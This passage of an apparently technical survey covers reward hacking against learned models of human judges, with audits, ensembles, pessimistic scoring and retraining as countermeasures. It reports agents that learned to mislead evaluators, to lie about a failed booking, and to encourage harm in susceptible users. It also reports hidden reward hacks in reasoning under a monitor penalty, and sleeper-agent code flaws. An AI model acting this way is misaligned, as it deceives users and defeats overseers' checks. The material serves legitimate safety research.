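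The opponents in these games followed prompts and had not trained against the overseer. More capable models wrote more hidden flaws that worked, but those flaws were no better concealed. The measured slopes therefore reflect general skill more than an understanding of the judge. The Go adversaries got their results by training against a fixed target, and an agent that trained against a frozen judge would probably improve faster than these slopes suggest.

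A larger model of a human, trained on the same verdicts, gets closer to the person's opinion but not to the truth. It may not even get closer to the person's opinion, since Suh and colleagues found that larger role-playing simulators were no better for training than smaller ones. Scaling would be enough if the judge's ability to catch misleading outputs kept pace with the agent's ability to produce them under training, and if the person being modeled could judge those outputs correctly. When the agent's work is beyond the person's understanding, the second condition is likely to fail first. Designers could let a more capable judge use its own knowledge where the person's runs out, but it would then no longer be predicting a human verdict, and they would need some other reason to trust it.

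## Whether a fooled model is easier to notice than a manipulated person

Designers can correct a failing judge only if they notice the failure. A fooled model and a manipulated person both give high scores to poor work, so the scores alone look like success. The two differ in what designers can do to detect the failure.

| Question | Live judge | Frozen human model |
|---|---|---|
| Can designers reset the judge and rerun it on the same input? | No, because the person remembers | Yes, as often as they like |
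| Can an uninfluenced person check the result? | Yes, but two people may disagree for ordinary reasons | Yes, and the average disagreement measures the model's error |
| Does the exploit look strange? | Seldom, because it has to appeal to a person | Sometimes, unless it also appeals to people |
| Can researchers read the judge's internals? | No | Yes, but they are hard to interpret |
| What does a check cost? | A second person's time | Little for a rerun, but a person's time for an outside opinion |

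### What a fresh person can see

A fresh person is someone the agent has not influenced, whose verdict is H0 in the earlier notation. A second opinion from a fresh person can expose both an influence shift and model error. In the invented example with four options, it catches slow persuasion and the meaningless string. Whichever judge the designers use, it misses the flattering report, because the fresh person also has the fixed human flaw that the report exploits.

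The check is still easier to do on a model. A live judge's verdict may rest on months of conversation, which the fresh person would have to read. People also disagree without being manipulated, as the crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* often did, so a single disagreement with a live judge is weak evidence of manipulation. With a frozen model, designers can collect many people's verdicts on the same output and compare their average with the model's fixed score.

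### Asking the judge again

An easier check is to ask the judge to explain or confirm the verdict. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with fifty people, who compared pairs of AI responses and then justified their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of 200 such trials. One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which calls Lucifer itself a planet, as "specific and accurate."

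About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so the 91% probably overstates how many were completely fooled. The experiment also changed only the record of a choice, not the person's taste. Still, people who readily defend a choice they never made are unreliable judges of whether their own standards have shifted.

Language-model judges can't be relied on to report their earlier choices correctly either. Wu calmly told fifteen of them that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. Removing the judge's written reasons from the conversation raised the rate for one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu described the choice correctly but openly pressed the judge to abandon it, the median judge gave in 91.4% of the time. But designers don't need a model judge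 to remember anything, because they can delete the conversation and run a fresh copy on the original pair of responses.

Nobody can do that with a person, so the nearest substitute is a model fitted to the person's choices. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 workshop paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, fits a very small recurrent network, with four hidden units, to a person's record of choices and rewards. It then computes where the network's preference would settle if one option kept going unrewarded. In log-odds, this point moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to 1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards, a rise in probability from about 44% to 75%. The paper proposes a monitor that flags anyone whose settling point drifts outside the normal range.

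The proposal covers only two tasks, choosing between two options and pressing or not pressing a key, the same kinds that Dezfouli and colleagues used. Both tasks produce a long, regular record of choices, and the researchers had unmanipulated players to compare with. A person who grades essays for months leaves a much messier record, and may change standards because they have learned something. Drift in the fitted model shows that the person's choices changed, but not whether anyone steered them. Designers can easily check a frozen human model for changes by comparing its weights with a stored copy.

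### Whether the exploit looks strange

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Researchers compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal tended to score the answers with those words higher. This comparison needs a judge that can score many answers consistently, which is hard for people to do.

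Even so, the diagnosis took months. A goblin in a single answer can be charming, and the exploit looked strange only across many answers. When staff first counted, after the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175%, which did not seem especially alarming. They found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it overused the word too.

An exploit that works on live judges can look like an improvement even across many users, because a test that counts users' approval cannot reveal that the agent has learned to win approval too easily. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for GPT-4o. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the change weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI admitted that its evaluations had generally looked good before release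 and that users in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different users, had seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers had thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it and later rolled it back.

Both stories concern exploits that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many go unnoticed. Exploits of a model's errors can be well hidden. Anthropic describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models. It withstood black-box red-teaming, in which testers look for bad behavior without access to the model's internals.

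The usual test of a reward model may not reveal a problem either. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a dataset of comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on the standard test by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing half of them left no information in the comparisons. When a model trained on those labels picked the best of up to 64 responses, its picks were no better than random ones, according to a model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores it gave its picks rose steadily with the number of responses, because it always picked the response it scored highest. Comparison with a clean reference model exposed even the 10% corruption, but developers seldom have a model they know is clean.

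### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people miss errors in the work of agents trained on a stand-in for human judgment. They trained 7-billion-parameter agents on two tasks. In one, the agent answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and a reward model scored the argument. In the other, the agent wrote a program and earned reward if the program passed the two simplest available tests. This rule imitated human evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

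People then judged the agents' work. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run tests. The table covers questions the agent got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
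| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the agents' accuracy, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Evaluators who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained agents' work and wrote slightly more tests, so the higher approval was not due to less effort. The trained agents invented more convincing evidence, contradicted themselves less, and wrote programs that were hard to follow but passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically tried.

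These evaluators were fresh people in the sense used above, since the agents had never dealt with them. They missed the errors because they shared a weakness with the stand-in. But other people could find the errors with more time. Several readers without a time limit had settled the correct answers to the reading questions. A 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read, five times as long as the evaluators had. For the programming problems, a full set of about 34 tests each exposed the faulty programs. A recheck under the same conditions as the original judgment will therefore mostly repeat its mistakes.

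In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the training code. The reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. The code also cut the agent's copy so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they restored the text and used a newer agent with the general reward model, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the exploit disappeared. The exploit also disappeared when they used the newer agent and cut the text again, although accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text does not fully explain the exploit.

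They did not test the other two settings or repeat the human study. Their critique undermines the claim that ordinary training teaches agents to mislead people. It casts much less doubt on the measurements of what hurried people fail to notice, because the evaluators did accept those answers.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model writing the program. They first applied it to a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared. The probe scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, but it did hardly better than guessing on their own agent's programs. A method that finds planted faults may therefore fail on faults that arise in training.

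Researchers could use such a probe on a frozen judge, but not on a person. This is an advantage in principle, though the failure of the agent's probe is a reason not to rely on it yet. Access to a model's internals can also help an attacker. Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary that read its target network's internal state while learning to steer it.

### Agents that single out susceptible users

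An exploit is harder to find when the agent uses it on only a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the ratings of simulated users. In one setting, users described a problem such as drinking or gambling. Most rewarded sound advice, but those whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement to continue.

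Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the agent learned to encourage them and to advise everyone else properly. This brings the most reward because treating everyone alike would displease one of the groups. The agent learned the same distinction when the profiles contained no explicit statement that these users were gullible.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not expose the agent. When 2% of users were susceptible, it scored no differently from the model before training. Language-model judges did better when given conversations like those used in training. They usually detected blatant harm, such as support for substance abuse, but could miss subtler steering. They might have found nothing in other conversations, which would not have prompted the behavior.

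Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before the agent learned from them. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best. In another setting, the agent's booking tool always failed. Without a filter, the agent learned to tell users the booking had succeeded. With a filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

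Another countermeasure mixed ordinary safety data into the training data. Even when the safety data made up 75% of the mix, it did little to change the harmful behavior, but it improved the agent's scores on the standard tests. Reading the agent's written reasoning did not help much either, because the agent usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

In one test that worked well, the researchers gave the agent two versions of the same user with different character traits and compared its replies. Designers can run this test on any agent by writing the profiles themselves, provided they think of the trait that matters. Simulated users make that trait easier to find, because the designers have every profile and rating from training and can search them for groups that reward bad advice. With real users, the corresponding traits may not be in the data.

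A single reward model that knows nothing about the user would prevent this kind of targeting, since there would be no susceptible minority to please. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that an agent usually knows nothing about the individual paid annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. An exploit of a shared weakness will probably turn up more widely, so a random check is more likely to find it.

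### Training against a detector

When the filter made the agent in the booking task stop lying, the agent switched to something the filter was less likely to catch. Training favors such replacements because they are penalized less often. Suppose an exploit earns 1 point, and 4 points are deducted if a detector catches it. If the detector catches it half the time, the exploit loses 1 point on average and training discourages it. A version caught only 10% of the time gains 0.6 points on average, so training reinforces it if the agent happens to find it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes the same argument about safety monitors in general and concludes that more training can make an agent less safe.

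Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which the detector read the agent's reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward through unintended shortcuts. In one small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

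If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who tracked only mentions of hacking would have concluded that it had become much rarer. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed about constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop.

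The same thing can happen to any check on a human model. If designers penalize whatever a fresh reviewer flags, the agent will avoid those outputs, either by doing better work or by producing exploits the reviewer doesn't recognize. A check that stays out of training remains more reliable. Discarding every agent that fails it can still make it less reliable, but this selection is weaker than training, as with the repeated inspections that Kumar and Garrabrant discussed.

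### What a random audit would find

The simplest check to keep out of training is a random audit. Suppose a share p of the agent's outputs are exploits, and reviewers recheck n outputs and recognize a share r of the exploits they see. The chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − p·r)^n

If 1% of outputs are exploits, and reviewers recheck 200 outputs and recognize every exploit they see, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The table shows how this chance falls under less favorable conditions.

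| Conditions | Chance that 200 rechecks find an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1% of outputs are exploits, and reviewers recognize all of them | 87% |
| Reviewers recognize half | 63% |
| Reviewers recognize 35% | 50% |
| Exploits reach only 2% of users, and reviewers read ten outputs from each of 20 users | 33% |
| Exploits are 1% of what those 2% of users receive | 4% |

The 35% comes from the reading task of Wen and colleagues, where evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after the language model was trained with the task's own reward model. Before that training, they recognized 59% of wrong answers, which would have given the audit a 69% chance. Training against the stand-in would therefore have weakened the audit as well, even if the agent made no more mistakes than before.

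In the fourth row, half of the outputs that susceptible users receive are exploits, so the overall rate is still 1%. A random sample of 200 single outputs would still have an 87% chance of including an exploit, because the outputs are drawn without regard to who received them. But reviewers who want to follow whole conversations have to read several outputs from the same user. If they pick 20 users at random, the chance of including a susceptible one is only 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. If they do include one, they will almost certainly see an exploit.

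In the last row, exploits make up one output in 5,000 overall, so restoring the 87% chance would take about 10,000 rechecks. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. At those rates, 200 rechecks cost $300 to $600 and 10,000 cost $15,000 to $30,000. That pays for three minutes per item, which was too little time to catch most of the wrong answers.

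Reviewers also have to distinguish exploits from false alarms. If 1% of outputs contain an exploit, a sample of 200 will include two on average, and reviewers who recognize half of them will flag one. If they also wrongly flag 5% of the sound outputs, they will raise about ten false alarms. Someone then has to examine all eleven flagged outputs more carefully.

An audit needs far fewer rechecks when auditors know where to look. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 27 times the average rate per response. In the last row of the table, confining the 200 rechecks to the susceptible users would bring the chance back to 87%. With real people, designers would first have to identify those users. George and colleagues found that a model fitted to a person's ordinary choices partly predicted how easily an adversary could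 steer that person (a correlation of −0.60), but again only in simple games.

A model of a human judge gives designers more ways to choose what to recheck. They can look first at the outputs with the highest scores, where selection concentrates the judge's errors, at outputs that several models disagree on, or at conversations that a second simulated user rates very differently. These methods use no human time until a person reviews the selected cases. They don't help with the flattering report unless that reviewer has more time or information than the person whose verdicts the model predicts.

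## Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Reviewers can use disagreement between models to choose which outputs to recheck. Designers can also build disagreement into the reward. They train several models of the human judge (an ensemble), score each output with all of them, and combine the scores cautiously, so that an output gets a lower reward when the models disagree about it. If this works, an exploit stops being rewarded before anyone has to notice it.

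### Three ways to combine the scores

Let R₁(y) to R_k(y) be the scores that k models give to an output y, and let R̄(y) be their average. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rewards:

Mean: R̄(y)

Minimum: the lowest of R₁(y), …, R_k(y)

Penalized mean: R̄(y) − λ · (1/k) · Σ (Rᵢ(y) − R̄(y))²

The penalized mean is the mean of the models' scores minus λ times their variance, where the constant λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized. Some researchers use the standard deviation instead of the variance. The minimum and the penalized mean are both pessimistic scores, because disagreement among the models lowers them.

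The models' scores need a common zero point before anyone combines them. Comparisons show only which response is better, so two models can agree on every comparison while one scores everything 5 points higher. The minimum would then always be the lower-scoring model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

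In this invented example, three models score three outputs, and λ is 0.5.

| Output | Person's verdict | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Meaningless string | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Padded report | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8.0 | 7 | 7.7 |

If the agent can produce only the first two outputs, the mean ranks the string above the honest report, because two of the three models badly overrate the string. Both pessimistic scores rank the honest report higher. The minimum avoids overrating an output as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it. If the models' errors are independent, taking the minimum also makes heavy tails lighter, since three errors that each exceed x with probability 1/x² all exceed it with probability 1/x⁶.

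The padded report scores higher than the honest one under all three rules. Every model has learned to overrate length, so the models' scores vary no more for the padded report than for the honest one.

### An early success

Coste and colleagues used almost the same setup as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five proxies on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples.

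With proxies of 44 million parameters and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30%, or up to about 75% with noisy labels. Neither pessimistic score led to overoptimization in these tests, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single proxy, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Four or five proxies gave most of the benefit, and the ensembles still helped when the proxies were larger or had more data.

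With noisy labels, the variance among the proxies grew by about 2.5 times during training when the agent optimized their mean, but by only about 20% when the reward included a penalty for variance. This suggests that the agent trained on the mean was exploiting individual proxies and that the penalty discouraged this.

### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models on human preference data and varied how much the models had in common. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. An ensemble could contain five models from different pretraining runs, or five from the same run that differed only in fine-tuning.

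All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, on two of the tasks they chose different responses more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often, so they overrated each other's choices.

The more varied ensembles worked better. With the largest reward models, each ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, which was then compared with the starting agent's summary. The pick won 90% of the time when the ensemble's models differed from pretraining onward and 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, against 85.3% for the average single model. A larger reward model judged the comparisons. In general, taking the minimum score did worse than the other rules and the plain mean was at or near the top, though pessimistic scores had a slight advantage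 with small models on this task. Coste and colleagues' main experiments used even smaller models, which may partly explain why pessimism helped them more.

Some exploits survived even in the varied ensembles because every model in the ensemble rewarded them. Agents trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Agents trained on summary quality doubled the length of their summaries and copied much more of the original text. Agents trained on factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to be wrong.

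Models trained on the same data can agree in this way even when they start from different seeds. Suppose people slightly prefer longer answers in a dataset where no answer exceeds 200 words. Five models trained on it might learn that each extra word is worth between 0.09 and 0.11 points. The data doesn't show where this stops being true, so the minimum rule still adds at least 0.09 points per word for an answer of 2,000 words. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles often estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

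### How many judges an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors weaken an ensemble. If each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1/k + ρ·(k − 1)/k)

Averaging k judges whose errors have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ reduces the error variance as much as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four learned judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If their errors had equal variance, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones. The estimate is rough because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned judge. Noise in that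 judge appears as an error shared by the whole panel, and any mistake it shares with the panel goes undetected.

The scores of several model judges cannot by themselves reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose three models each give a report an 8. The person they model might also give it an 8, or might give it a 4, in which case all three models are wrong by 4 points. The models' scores are the same either way, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. To detect a shared error, designers need an outside check or a further assumption about the errors.

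In another test, judges picked one of 32 solutions to each of 120 grade-school math problems. The agent was weak and solved only 3% of the problems in a single try. Selecting by the mean score of five judges gave a correct solution 10% of the time, and selecting by the minimum or the penalized mean gave one about 11% of the time. The differences among these three methods were not statistically significant, but the five judges together beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points.

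### The same collapse with four evaluators

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on grade-school math without giving it the correct answers. They gave each solution to a language model with the question "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "Yes" as the reward. At first the method worked almost as well as training on the true answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%.

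With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The agent had learned to repeat its final answer and insist that it was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the agent itself and frozen models from three other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

They did not test the minimum rule, but averaging logarithms is already somewhat pessimistic. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average reward is −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 for four evaluators at 0.5. The agent therefore had to find wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. It found them even though the three frozen models came from different developers, which made the ensemble more varied than those Eisenstein and colleagues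 had tested.

Giving the evaluator the correct answer to a few problems was much more effective. With the answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1%, it declined only slightly. The agent could not see which problems had this check. Afrin and Shihab's proof requires this kind of outside information, and very little of it was enough. However, this remedy requires some answers that are certain to be correct.

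### Merging several models into one

An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much compute to run as a single model. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, reduce the compute needed with a mixture-of-experts reward model, in which some layers have several copies, called experts. One expert processes every input, and a router selects which of the seven others to use. After training, Fu and Xue average the experts' weights to obtain an ordinary reward model of the original size.

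In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, the merged models generally led to higher gold scores than ensembles of four models under any of the three rules. They also did better than an earlier method that averages the weights of separately trained models. But their gold scores still peaked and then fell. With six of the seven selectable experts active during training, the merged model reached a higher peak before declining, while the unmerged version's gold score generally kept rising. Merging may therefore lose some of the protection from having different experts. The gold model was trained on the same preference data, so it could also have missed errors it shared with the others.

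### Estimating uncertainty with one model

Other methods estimate how unsure a single reward model is. A Bayesian linear model, for example, computes a list of features z for each response and assigns the response an uncertainty of

√(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Here H is a matrix recording how much the training comparisons varied along each feature. Uncertainty is high when a response has features that the comparisons rarely tested, but it is low for a misleading feature that appeared in thousands of them. If the two responses in each of 10,000 comparisons differed by one unit of length, the uncertainty due to length for a response 50 units long would be only about 50/√10,000, or 0.5.

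*RewardUQ* (2026) compared this method with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to produce varied scores. The Bayesian model led in most settings but trailed an ensemble on one of the three training datasets. Model size and the choice of starting model affected the results most, and the larger models tended to be overconfident. The study measured accuracy and calibration on fixed comparisons and trained no agents, so it does not show which method would best withstand optimization.

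Two other papers from 2026 change the reward model and report less exploitation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the score from a few hidden factors, a design meant to suppress biases toward length and style. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses calibrated error ranges to give unreliable scores less influence on training.

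Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, test for unfamiliarity more directly. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. The table shows how often this method picked a correct answer from 512 attempts by a 3-billion-parameter agent.

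| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, although the small network had trained only on grade-school math. The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical response. On the two harder tests, this worked better than any method that used the score. Most of the gain therefore came from avoiding strange answers, and little from judging better which ordinary answers were right.

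### Why the good outputs need coverage

Suppose a model's score M(y) is always within u(y) of the uninfluenced person's verdict H0(y). The difference M(y) − u(y) is then a lower confidence bound, meaning that the person's verdict is at least this high. Let ŷ be the output with the highest lower bound, and y\* any output the designers would have liked. Then

H0(ŷ) ≥ M(ŷ) − u(ŷ) ≥ M(y\*) − u(y\*) ≥ H0(y\*) − 2u(y\*)

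The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because ŷ has the highest lower bound. The agent therefore loses at most 2u(y\*) compared with y\*. If it maximizes M instead, the same reasoning guarantees only H0(y\*) − u(y\*) − u(ŷ), and the agent may choose an output where u(ŷ) is very large. Suppose the person would give y\* an 8 and u(y\*) is 0.5. Pessimism guarantees a verdict of at least 7. An agent that maximizes M could choose an output with an uncertainty of 10, which lowers the guarantee to −2.5.

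The training data cover an output if they include enough comparisons of it, or of similar outputs, to make u small. The pessimistic guarantee requires the data to cover only a good output, not the bad ones. This matters in practice because, as Yu and colleagues point out, designers can collect examples of good responses but cannot list every exploit.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show what can go wrong without coverage. Under the usual model of preferences, a response that is worse by one point still wins a comparison about 27% of the time, so a bad response that appears in only one comparison may win by luck and look good. They construct a case in which DPO and several similar methods then lose more than 0.15 of true value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with at least 10% probability.

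Keeping the agent close to its starting point did not prevent this, because the starting agent may often produce responses that the comparisons hardly cover. Rashidinejad and Tian's own method guarantees that the agent will do nearly as well as the best policy the data cover. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) pursues a similar goal by training several copies of the agent and using the lowest of the scores they imply.

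These guarantees depend on u being a true limit on the error. In the example with three models, the padded report's scores vary by only a point around their average, but that average is 4 points too high. An ensemble's spread is therefore a poor substitute for u when the models share an error.

### An agent that defers to a mentor

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will not learn whether unfamiliar actions are good. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter let such an agent hand decisions to a mentor, who can be a person.

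Their agent considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it gains experience. It selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest. Before acting, it also randomly draws one probable model of the world and one of the mentor. If these models predict that the mentor would earn more than the agent's worst-case expected reward, by at least a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

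Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the rate at which it asks for help falls toward zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, and the agent learns to favor the one with the higher reward.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event that a program of limited complexity can recognize, the agent considers a model of the world that matches the real one until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterward. Experience can't rule this model out while the event has never happened. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore expects nothing from causing the event and avoids it. The chance that the agent never causes the event first is at least

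1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to this altered model. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. An initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise w. Even so, the agent is an idealization, because nobody can carry out its calculations except in very simple settings.

If the judge is a model of a human, a pessimistic agent that avoids unprecedented events would probably not submit a kind of string that nobody has ever submitted. It would have no such reason to avoid flattery, because people have flattered one another many times.

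### What pessimism costs

The same caution applies to good events without precedent, so the agent leaves the first attempt at anything new, including a new kind of cure or proof, to its mentor. Ensembles can have a similar effect on ordinary work. Suppose a fourth output in the earlier example is an unusually original report that the person would give a 9, and the models score it 9, 8 and 4. Its mean is 7, which beats the honest report's 6. Its minimum is 4 and its penalized mean is 4.7, so an agent using either pessimistic score would choose the honest report and lose 3 points of the person's approval.

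Coste and colleagues warn that taking the minimum score can reduce performance for this reason. Pessimism also does not help a good response that looks bad because it lost its only comparison by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian treat this as a separate problem and gradually adjust the labels to reduce the influence of such poorly supported comparisons.

A smaller penalty rejects fewer good outputs but lets more exploits through. On grade-school math, Yu and colleagues got 72.5% of answers right with a weak penalty and 81.0% with a strong one. They could compare the settings because they had the true answers. Coste and colleagues found that a wide range of penalties worked in their setup, so the exact choice mattered less there.

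### Where everyone agrees and is wrong

Pessimism lowers the score where the models disagree about what a person would say, but it does not detect cases where the person would be wrong. If people reliably overrate flattering reports, well-trained models will too, with little disagreement, and more data would reduce that disagreement further. A pessimistic agent may choose flattery over honest work of an unfamiliar kind, because the data cover flattery so well.

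Disagreement among people can sometimes help. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when the people who labeled the data disagreed, as well as when the model is unsure. It reports 93.6% fewer exploits in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators rejected the trained agent's wrong answers about a third of the time, so recording split verdicts could have marked some of those answers as doubtful. But people also disagree about honest answers to contested questions, so those answers would lose reward, while a flattering report that everyone liked would keep all of it.

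## Retraining the human model on fresh judgments

A pessimistic agent avoids outputs that the human model can't judge reliably. Designers can instead ask people to judge those outputs and retrain the model on their answers. They alternate between optimizing the agent and retraining the model on judgments of its new outputs, so the model learns about the outputs the agent currently produces, where the model's errors do the most damage. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general shift from fixed reward models toward updating the reward model and the agent together.

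### What k rounds should gain

Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning law to this cycle. In a single round that moves the agent a distance d, the gold score rises by d(a − b·log d). Suppose the designers split that distance into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one. Every round then gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

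Using k rounds instead of one increases the gain by b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the agent a distance d from its starting point.

In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single round peaks at a gold score of 1.8 when d = 4.5. Covering the same distance in four rounds adds 0.4 × 4.5 × log 4, or about 2.5, for a score of 4.3. The designers could also run each round to its own peak, which would bring the total distance to 18 and the score to 7.2. The formula therefore implies that the best score grows in proportion to k without limit, which can't be right. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, because their law breaks down over very short distances.

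Retraining leaves the a·d term unchanged. The model's errors on unfamiliar outputs mainly determine b, and fresh verdicts correct those errors. But each new model still makes random errors, so selecting on noise does as much harm as before.

### Retraining with a simulated person

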